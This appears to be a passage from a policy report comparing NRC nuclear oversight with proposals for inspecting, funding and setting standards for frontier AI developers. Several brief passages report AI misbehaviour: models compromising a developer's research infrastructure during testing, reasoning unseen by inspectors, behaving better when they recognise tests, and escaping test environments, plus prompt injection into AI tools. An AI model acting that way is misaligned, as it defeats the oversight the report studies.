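- **Internal deployment:** which staff and agents use the newest model, which systems it can reach, and which alarms it has set off.
- **Staff discussions:** the messages and meeting notes that show why the company went ahead despite a warning.

To use this evidence, inspectors would need about the same access to internal systems as the company's safety staff, and the right to question anyone. They would also have to test the models, including versions without safeguards, and sometimes examine the weights, the numbers that training produces. They would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

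Inspectors would also need to see test plans in advance. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards during the Hugging Face break-in and also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. An inspector could have prevented this only by working inside the company and examining the plan for isolating the models before the tests began.

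An AI company is in one respect easier to inspect than a reactor, because an agent's commands can leave a complete record, while a valve in the wrong position may leave none. But the logs are too long for anyone to read in full, and models can do some of their reasoning without writing it out. Inspectors would have to search the logs with software and rely partly on the company's summaries, so the company could hide things from them.

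### Continuous supervision by a dedicated team

The supervision of large American banks is probably a better guide to this work than the resident inspector's rounds. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The banks file daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supervisors spend most of their time on these reports, but they also meet regularly with everyone from board members to specialists, and investigate a subject in depth when the answers worry them. They can demand almost any document and decide for themselves what to ask for.

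A company can prepare for a fixed test or a standard report much more easily than for a supervisor who may ask about anything. Continuous supervision also covers the months between releases, when a developer may be using its newest model to build the next one. And a team that has followed one company for years knows its systems and its managers well enough to notice when something is unusual.

Keeping inspectors on site is expensive, so it makes sense only where there are few firms and accidents do great harm. Frontier AI seems to fit. Placing 15 to 20 inspectors at each of five to ten developers would take between 75 and 200 people. By comparison, two resident inspectors at each of America's 54 nuclear reactor sites add up to 108.

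Supervisors can work from almost anywhere. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, keeps staff in the banks' offices, while British regulators tend to work from their own. For AI, working on site matters most when supervisors examine a model's weights, because a copy in a government building would give thieves a second target. Being on site also has some value because people can discuss in person what they want to keep out of the logs, and those who want to report something may prefer to do it face to face. It would be of little use, though, if supervisors had no right to read the logs.

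### Capture and its remedies

The main drawback of continuous supervision is the risk of capture. Supervisors have wide discretion over what to investigate and how firmly to respond. They also promise confidentiality to get companies to cooperate, so outsiders cannot easily tell when they are too lenient. Some may hope for a much better-paid job at the company, and others spend so long among its staff that they come to share the staff's view of what is normal.

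Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) proposes several remedies. Supervisors should move to another company at least every five years, do some of their traditional on-site work off site, and wait several years before taking a job with a company they have supervised. The paper also suggests dividing the work between several agencies, having other organisations review it, and appointing a devil's advocate. Most of these remedies would suit AI, with some complications. Supervisors who rotate among five to ten fierce rivals would know the secrets of each, so rotation would need strict confidentiality rules. And if several agencies share the work, each may assume that another is watching.

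The most useful of these remedies for AI is probably the horizontal examination, in which supervisors check the same subject at every company. For example, a regulator could compare how each developer isolates its tests, and a supervisor who had got used to weak practice at one company would see better practice at another. These examinations also help with risks that can't be seen in any single company's records. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics complained that supervisors had watched banks one at a time and neglected how banks endangered each other.

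Supervisors also have to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. Its supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but had not got it to fix them in time. The NRC's colour grades reduce this problem by tying each grade to a response. AI has no comparable scale yet, so its supervisors would have to rely more on their own judgement, which companies could dispute more easily.

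### Who appoints the inspector and who can end the access

Most of the 2026 proposals would place an outside observer inside AI companies, but they differ on who that person should work for.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. The evaluators, who could come from an organisation such as METR, which evaluates frontier models, would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, without waiting for its competitors. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and the right to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. They could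 also publish what access they did not receive, which would make it embarrassing to shut them out.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and Amodei now wants legislation to include them. Until a law requires the arrangement, it depends on Anthropic's promise. Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* addresses part of this weakness. It recommends that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that a rating and assignment system would keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

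Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the government to secure the access and third parties to use it. A few evaluators would join the company's internal chat, search its logs, request conversations with executives and investigate incidents. He complains that evaluators whom developers invite after an incident now get just six days. He prefers third parties to officials because the government lacks the expertise, departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, and safety staff already trust the evaluators. He also thinks embedding officials would be too intrusive, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in private companies.

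Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. In the meantime, the White House would tell companies what it wants, by telephone if necessary, and they would probably comply because they fear the alternatives. This could work quickly, but it would also let a president send investigators to a company that had annoyed him and spare a friendly one. Leicht himself calls the situation objectionable. He expects evaluators to become tougher once companies can no longer choose whether to admit them, but concedes that social ties could still bias evaluators towards the companies and that they would need government oversight.

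*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November policy document with no named author, is closer to the nuclear model. It would place a dedicated team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. Their work would cover national security and exclude content moderation and business decisions, which partly answers Leicht's worry about intrusion. The framework does not specify which agency would employ the examiners, how long they would stay at one company, or who could dismiss them. These omissions matter because the examiners would need independence from the administration as well as from the companies.

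The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). It is voluntary and has four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The companies are to hire the outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), but the control standards and board reviews are not due until January. The auditors may therefore have to start before the standards exist.

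Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves", which fairly describes an audit in which the company picks the auditor. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

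*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares bills now in Congress that would go further. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

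| Arrangement | Who appoints the inspector | What access is guaranteed | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | The NRC | Premises, activities and records, under federal rules | The government |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators, before any law | The company | Employee-like access, by the company's promise | The company |
| Leicht's embedded oversight, before any law | Not settled; the White House would endorse suitable organisations | Logs, internal chat and executives, under White House pressure | The White House, or a company willing to defy it |
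| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The federal government, through an unnamed agency | Full access to facilities and models, if enacted | The government |
| White House Accord | The company | None in law | The company |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Testing before internal or external deployment, if enacted | The government |

A company cannot choose or dismiss its NRC inspector, and of the AI proposals, only the framework and the SAFE AI Act would clearly copy this. Under both, inspectors would work for the government, and Leicht's objection has some force here. Federal employees have worked inside private reactor companies for almost fifty years without taking over the business, but they spend much of their time looking at equipment. Someone who reads an AI company's internal messages also learns its business plans and its staff's private opinions, so the law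 would have to limit what inspectors may pass on to the rest of the government.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Inspectors also depend on employees who tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

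The three researchers dispute this. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that one of them believes the company fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Korbak described being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

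Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. A company does need to protect information that would help someone steal a model or attack its systems. But whichever account is right, OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged violations and decided the punishment. Other employees now have a reason to say less to an evaluator, even one the company has invited in.

Nuclear workers have clearer protection. A licensee may not punish an employee for giving the NRC information about a possible violation, or use an employment contract or settlement to discourage it. California's SB 53 protects certain AI employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. It does not mention private evaluators, and a routine working conversation with METR would seldom count as such a report. Britain has similar gaps.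 *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists both whistleblower protection and the lack of statutory powers for access to models.

A law on embedded evaluators should therefore make it lawful for staff to speak to them, and should protect ordinary conversations as well as formal complaints. The evaluators would have to keep the company's information confidential, but would have the right to report dangers to the regulator. The company could still punish leaks to anyone else.

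### A right of access in place of residence

Resident inspection could work for frontier developers if it is adapted. AI has no fixed site where a person can observe the hazard, but developers' own systems hold most of the evidence, so a legal right to read them would give an AI regulator what residence gives the NRC. The regulator should choose the inspection team and rotate its members. The ban on announcing an inspector's arrival should also cover automatic alerts that tell managers when an inspector opens a log.

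Like the licence, this would not reach open-weight models after release, because the developer has no logs of what people do with their copies.

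## Fees: who pays the regulator and how many payers there are

American reactor companies pay for most of the NRC's work, including the inspectors in their own plants. This looks like a conflict of interest, and critics of industry-funded AI oversight have the same worry. How serious the conflict is depends on who sets the fees and what a company can do if it dislikes the regulator's findings.

### How the NRC collects its money

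Congress decides each year how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may spend. A 2019 law requires the agency to recover nearly all of that sum from applicants and licensees, apart from the cost of listed activities that taxpayers fund. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the latest figures.

| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Budget set by Congress | 971.5 |
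| Excluded activities, which taxpayers fund | 152.6 |
| Total to recover in fees | 818.8 |
| Part recovered through service fees | 188.2 |
| Part recovered through annual fees | 630.6 |

Service fees cover work for a particular company, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. The NRC charges $337 an hour for most of this work. It gets that rate by dividing $788.9 million in salaries and overheads by the 2.34 million hours its staff spend directly on regulation. Applicants for advanced reactors pay only $154 an hour, because Congress decided in 2024 that they should not pay for overheads.

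Annual fees cover the rest. Power reactors owe $527.6 million in total, which the NRC divides equally among 95 reactors, at $5.554 million each. A charge for spent fuel brings the usual bill to $5.879 million. The 95th reactor is Palisades in Michigan, which recently returned to operating status. Without it, each of the other 94 would have owed about $59,000 more, an increase of 1%. The NRC's income therefore hardly depends on any single reactor.

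### Why a compulsory fee differs from hiring an assessor

A reactor company cannot choose its inspectors, negotiate its annual fee or refuse to pay because it disliked a report. If it doesn't pay, the NRC can suspend its licence. A harsh finding doesn't reduce the NRC's income, and the company usually pays more after one because the NRC bills it for the extra inspection hours.

A company that hires its own assessor can switch to another. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market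 collapsed. Knowing that strict ratings would lose it customers was enough to make an agency lenient, even if it wasn't corrupt.

The White House Accord repeats this arrangement, because each of its six signatories will hire its own auditor. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Compulsory fees protect the NRC much less from the government. Its budget rose by $27.4 million in 2026, but it expected to have about 121 fewer staff working directly on regulation, mainly because of a federal resignation programme and other voluntary departures. After a 2025 executive order, it also capped its service fees for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. Once the fees for a review reach the cap, the applicant pays nothing more for further questions, which gives managers a reason to stop asking them.

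### What six AI companies would pay

Suppose an AI regulator has a yearly budget of B and n companies share the cost equally. Each company pays B/n.

A budget of $300 million a year is a reasonable example. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far above public pay scales. At that rate, it would cost $200 million a year to employ 200 engineers, enough for a bank-style team at each of ten developers. The other $100 million, for computing and everything else, is a guess.

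If the six companies in the Accord split this budget equally, each would pay $50 million, or 16.7% of it. Constellation runs about a fifth of American reactors, so it pays about a fifth of the reactors' annual fees, roughly $105 million, or 11% of the NRC's whole budget.

The two industries therefore differ less in the share paid by their largest payers than in the shares paid by the rest. Many reactor companies own only one or two reactors and pay 1 or 2% of the annual reactor fees, while every AI company in the example pays a sixth of the total.

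The $50 million charge would be trivial for some companies and heavy for others:

| Company's yearly revenue | The charge as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $500 million, where California's "large developer" category begins | 10% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% |
| $350 billion, about what Google's parent company earned in 2024 | 0.014% |

An equal charge would thus fall hardest on a new challenger. Charging in proportion to total revenue would fix this, but Google, Meta and Nvidia, which earn most of their money from advertising or chips, would then pay most of the bill. Spending on AI development is probably a better basis, and a regulator that licensed companies by their spending would already have the figures.

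If two of the six companies merged, the remaining five would each owe $60 million, an increase of 20%. In general, losing one of n equal payers raises the charge for the others by 1/(n − 1). A merger between two reactor companies does not raise the others' fees, because the NRC charges for each reactor and the number of reactors stays the same. A charge based on AI spending would also leave the others' fees unchanged, provided the merged company spent as much as the two had separately.

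A company might instead leave the system or refuse to pay. If the regulator could not recover the money from the other companies until the following year, it would be $50 million short, enough to pay 50 engineers. A company's threat to do this could influence the regulator's decisions even if the company never carried it out.

American banking has a precedent in the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised. Many of those banks could switch regulators by changing their charter type. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15% of the office's fee income in the years before the bank failed in 2008. The office had found serious problems there but was slow to act on them, and Congress later abolished it. Dependence on one payer was probably not the only reason for the office's leniency. But Washington Mutual's share was smaller than the sixth that each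 AI company would pay, and reactor companies, unlike many of the savings banks, cannot switch regulators.

### Proposals for an AI version of FINRA

The best-known 2026 proposal for industry funding came in July from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. He suggested an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms have to belong to FINRA and pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

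Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants industry to provide most of the oversight body's funding, so that it can afford top technical staff and large-scale testing. Independent experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board. Developers would at first submit their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would at first consult developers about its tests, and later write its own and keep them secret.

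The idea quickly won support from people who seldom agree. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day.

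A government version was already under discussion. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, describes a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. In July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. The report's sources said the plan would give both Silicon Valley and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. It remained unclear how the regulator would be funded, which is the detail that matters most for its independence from industry.

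FINRA's fees are compulsory, like the NRC's, but its members have more influence over how it spends them. FINRA's board, which has 10 industry governors and 12 public ones, sets FINRA's budget, while Congress sets the NRC's. FINRA also has thousands of members. An AI body would have a handful, and each could notice and resent a particular decision.

Kahn collects several complaints about FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement head, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, thought that at least 13 qualified. SLCG's clients may gain from criticism of brokers,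 but its count used public records that others can check.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies could do part of the work of AI regulation but could never replace public oversight. He also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors.

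### Separate money for standards and testing

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable. But they compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings. They doubt that a public majority on the board solves the problem, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. They call this "composition drift".

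Their remedy is to split the work into three parts and fund each one differently. AI companies would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use, but not for deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". Organisations with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations, perhaps a defence research institute and a civil rights group working together.

This puts the strictest rule in the right place, because a biased standard affects every later test, while other engineers can inspect a shared tool for faults. But shared tools can still favour the companies that build them, for instance by making some dangers easy to measure and others nearly impossible. The article is also less clear about who would pay the evaluators, the people a company has most reason to influence.

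Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before Hassabis did. Under this plan, companies that supply computing power would pay the fees and pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate as a percentage of spending on computing, and a federal supervisor would approve the body's budget. Anyone running a foreign or open-weight model on American computers would contribute. This is an advantage over licences and inspections, which don't reach open-weight models after release.

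Thomas argues that this levy would reduce any one developer's influence over the money. It would spread the cost widely, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply much of America's rented computing, so the regulator would still receive its money from a few large companies. Google would also be one of the developers the regulator oversaw. Unless the levy covered computers that developers own, it would give them a reason to stop renting.

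### Pooled funds and assigned assessors

The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills in Congress that rely on independent verification organisations, would have the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers under this and similar schemes. Government licensing would keep out unqualified organisations, but the licensed ones would still compete for the developers' business.

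The article proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to examine the developer carefully. This is a better incentive than an auditor has, at least for moderate losses. The incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because the policy limit caps the insurer's loss and there is little past data for pricing the risk. Reactor operators must also carry liability insurance, but it supplements NRC oversight rather than replacing it.

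Kalkar and colleagues keep the verification organisations but take the choice away from the developers. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their systems need.
2. A public body approves the fund's budget and fees, and independent auditors check its accounts every year.
3. For each evaluation, qualified organisations submit a plan and a price. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects technically weak plans before it compares prices.
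4. The committee assigns the work. The company can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.
5. The fund pays as the organisation completes agreed stages of the work. The payment does not depend on whether the results are favourable, and finding more failures earns no bonus.

Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

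The closest existing model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. The law requires those companies to fund the board, and the SEC oversees its budget. Drug companies also pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Kalkar and colleagues also consider Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about content. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust meant to last six years, but the board relies on Meta for any further funding.

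The design addresses the link between payer and assessor persuasively, but it is elaborate, and many of the institutions it needs don't exist yet. With only a few qualified evaluators, the committee might keep assigning the same ones to the same developers. An evaluator hoping for a later contract or job at a developer could also still be lenient.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a simpler federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. It would also collect fees from companies that opt in. Voluntary fees might get the body started sooner, but they would lack the main strength of the NRC's fees, because the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

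### The case for taxes

Funding the regulator through general taxation would remove the influence companies have as payers. Mergers and refusals to pay would not affect its income, and a $300 million budget would cost less than a dollar a year per American. Taxpayers already fund about 16% of the NRC's budget, which covers activities excluded from fees, including the oversight of state programmes and some work on homeland security.

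The usual objection to tax funding is that politicians control the money every year. A congressional committee that disliked a finding could cut the regulator's next budget, and a president could propose the cut. A tax-funded body may also get little money even when its subject is prominent. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, for example, receives $10 million a year. Thomas prefers industry money partly because he considers congressional appropriations unstable.

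NRC-style fees don't remove this control, because Congress still sets the total. They do weaken the usual excuse for cutting the agency's budget, since a cut saves taxpayers very little, but they also give the companies that pay them a reason to lobby for cuts.

A budget fixed for several years would help under either system. Nguyen and colleagues would put multi-year funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Congress could go further and let the regulator collect fees without yearly approval, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency does with banks. That would make it harder for Congress to punish the regulator for an unwelcome finding, but also to correct wasteful spending.

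### Fees that no company can withhold

Fees could also fund an AI regulator, with some changes. The NRC can absorb the loss of fees from a single reactor, but there are too few AI companies for an AI regulator to absorb the loss of one. Congress would have to make payment a condition of the licence, base the fee on companies' AI spending, and fix the regulator's budget for perhaps five years. The regulator would also need a reserve at least as large as its biggest payer's yearly bill. That bill is $50 million in the example, and would be higher if the fees were unequal. Where private evaluators do the testing, a public body should assign and pay them. Taxes should pay for writing the standards.

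These changes deal with the small number of payers, but a Congress that wanted a weaker regulator could still cut its budget when the five years ended. The NRC faces that risk every year.

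## Technical standards: settled reactor physics and fast-changing AI

A regulator with secure funding still has to defend each refusal. A company that has spent billions on a reactor or a model will ask why it cannot go ahead, and so will the politicians who support it. The regulator's answer is more convincing if the company failed to meet a written standard set before it applied.

### How a written test supports a refusal

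The NRC's rule on emergency cooling, for example, requires backup systems to keep the fuel from overheating if a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The applicant calculates how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would become, and the result must not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. NRC engineers can question the inputs and run the calculation again with their own software. If they get 2,300 degrees, the design fails, regardless of who is president or who the applicant is.

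Someone who wants a different outcome can legitimately look for a mistake in the calculation. Otherwise they have to persuade the NRC to change the rule for every applicant. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, answer comments and defend the new rule in court if someone challenges it. This makes it much harder to quietly favour one company, and it also prevents an official with a grudge from inventing a stricter limit for one.

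All this depends on engineers agreeing about what the calculation should include and what the limit means. If experts can defend opposite answers, a minister can treat the regulator's refusal as just an opinion and ask other experts for theirs.

### From accident analysis to safety goals

A temperature limit covers one kind of accident and does not show how safe the whole plant is. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method existed for calculating the overall safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Before then, engineers assumed particular severe accidents, used pessimistic figures and added several layers of protection.

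In the newer method, probabilistic risk assessment, analysts start with an event that could begin an accident and work out which further failures would have to follow to severely damage the fuel. The figures below are invented but realistic for a plant that loses its outside electricity supply.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The outside power supply fails | 0.04 per year, or once in 25 years |
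| Both emergency diesel generators fail | 0.0025 |
| Operators do not restore power in time | 0.1 |
| Core damage from this sequence | 0.00001 per year, or 1 in 100,000 |

The second figure is based on the assumption that each generator fails once in 20 attempts, independently of the other, so both fail once in 400. Analysts repeat this calculation for many sequences and add the results to get the plant's core damage frequency. If the total is 5 in 100,000 per year, the plant's risk is half the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

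A reactor's containment building should hold back radioactive material even after core damage. A large early release is one that starts before people nearby can leave. If a plant has core damage about 5 times in 100,000 years, and containment fails in one out of ten of those accidents, it would have a large early release about 5 times in 1,000,000 years. The benchmark is 10 times in 1,000,000 years, which is one tenth of the benchmark for core damage.

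Both benchmarks stand in for two health objectives that the commissioners adopted in 1986:

- The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within a mile of the plant, should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents.
- The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation, for people within ten miles, should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

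Roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the first objective allows an added risk of 5 in 10,000,000. A plant with a large early release once in 100,000 years would meet it if the release had at most a 5% chance of killing an average neighbour. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kadak (2008) gave the yearly risk of dying from cancer as 200 in 100,000. The second objective allows 0.1% of that, or 2 in a million.

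The NRC does not refuse a licence just because a plant misses these numbers. *SECY-89-102* (Chilk, 1990) records the commissioners' decision that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Staff were to use the goals to judge whether the rules as a whole were strict enough, but to decide on each plant by looking at the plant, its site and the rules. A refusal therefore rests on a limit such as the 2,200-degree one. The goals help explain why the NRC has such limits and how far it should go in adding more.

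The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. That omission is tolerable for reactors, which have fences and armed guards. Safety goals for AI with the same omission would miss much of the risk, because several of AI's worst dangers start with someone who wants to do harm.

### What AI testers cannot yet measure

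Nuclear engineers can focus on core damage because nearly every large radioactive release from a power reactor would start with it. AI harms have no such common stage. A cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, an agent that breaks out of its test environment and a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide share little that an engineer could measure.

Incident counts are not enough to tell whether AI is becoming safer. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 233 incidents of AI harm in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these figures severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to report. The totals also mix trivial and fatal cases, and nobody knows how many times AI was used, so incidents could have risen by 55% even if each use became safer.

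Reactor analysts also have few accidents to study. At the NRC's benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year, America's 95 reactors would together have one core damage accident about every 105 years, too rarely for anyone to confirm the figure by observation. Analysts therefore break the plant down into parts such as pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough to count. Plants have regularly tested their diesel generators for decades and recorded the results, and a generator of the same type at another plant will behave in much the same way.

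Researchers cannot yet divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. A rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor. Two copies of the same model also do not fail independently, so using one to check the other gives much less protection than a second backup generator gives a reactor. The filters and monitors that developers place around a model are more like separate components, but people look for ways past them. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

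Testing an AI model as a whole takes many trials. If the model passes n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free tests. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what people will ask, which is the hardest part to establish.

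Tests of AI models also become less useful over time. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. The leading models come to score near the top of a benchmark, which then no longer separates them, and testers often publish results without stating how uncertain those results are. Unlike a worn reactor pump, a model can also do better on a test because its details were published, since a developer may train the model, deliberately or by accident, on similar questions.

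Good test results may not hold once people use the model. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Williams and Scurrell also argue that developers test for a typical adult, although a reply that a security researcher would recognise as manipulation may look like ordinary conversation to a child. They cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025. No test before release would have found those attacks, because the attacks depended on how each organisation had set up its tools.

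### Reviews and release dates

If a review takes longer than the time between releases, the developer's next model is ready before the regulator has finished with the last one. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, roughly five months after Fable 5.

| Period | Length | Ratio to a five-month release cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated past review of an advanced reactor | 42 months | 8.4 |
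| Limit for new reactor reviews under the 2025 executive order | 18 months | 3.6 |
| Wait proposed by Amodei | 60 to 90 days | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Government access before release under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | 0.2 |

The estimate of 42 months comes from *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), by Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues at two American national laboratories. They propose letting AI agents handle much of the correspondence between the NRC and applicants, and estimate that this would cut a review to 15 months, which would still give a ratio of 3.

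The ratio matters less for reactors because a design may stay on sale for well over a decade and a plant may run for sixty years. But changing a design during review still causes trouble. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on its application, partly because it kept changing the design, including the valves of the emergency cooling system, and the NRC had to review the changes.

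The ratio also determines an AI regulator's workload. If five to ten developers each released a model every five months, the regulator would have 18 to 36 reviews under way at any time if each review took 18 months, or three to six if each took 90 days. These figures assume one line of models per developer, but most developers have several.

Both AI periods fit between releases. Amodei's wait would apply before a much stronger model helps build the next one, so it concerns internal use and would itself lengthen the cycle, whereas the June order offers the government early access under a voluntary framework. A ratio of 0.2 shows that testers would finish on time, but not whether 30 days is enough to find what they are looking for. It is probably enough to repeat existing tests, but designing a test for a new ability usually takes longer.

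### How stable nuclear knowledge has been

Reactor physics is settled in a way that AI is not, which is the usual contrast between the two fields. Engineers have known for generations how uranium splits and how much heat the fuel gives off after a shutdown. But they have been much less sure about how accidents unfold, what damage natural hazards can do to a plant, and how to judge a reactor unlike the existing ones.

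On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Safety analysis had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe rather than on a small leak made worse by a misleading instrument and human error.

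The accident also led to the numerical goals. Seven weeks later, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the agency consider adopting some, and the action plan described in NRC's *Task V.A* called for a clearer safety policy with quantitative goals where the subject allowed. The agency did not agree on the goals until 1986. In 1987 the committee also wanted an objective for how well a company runs its plant, but nobody had worked out how to measure that. In 1990 the commissioners acknowledged that this remained a major source of uncertainty.

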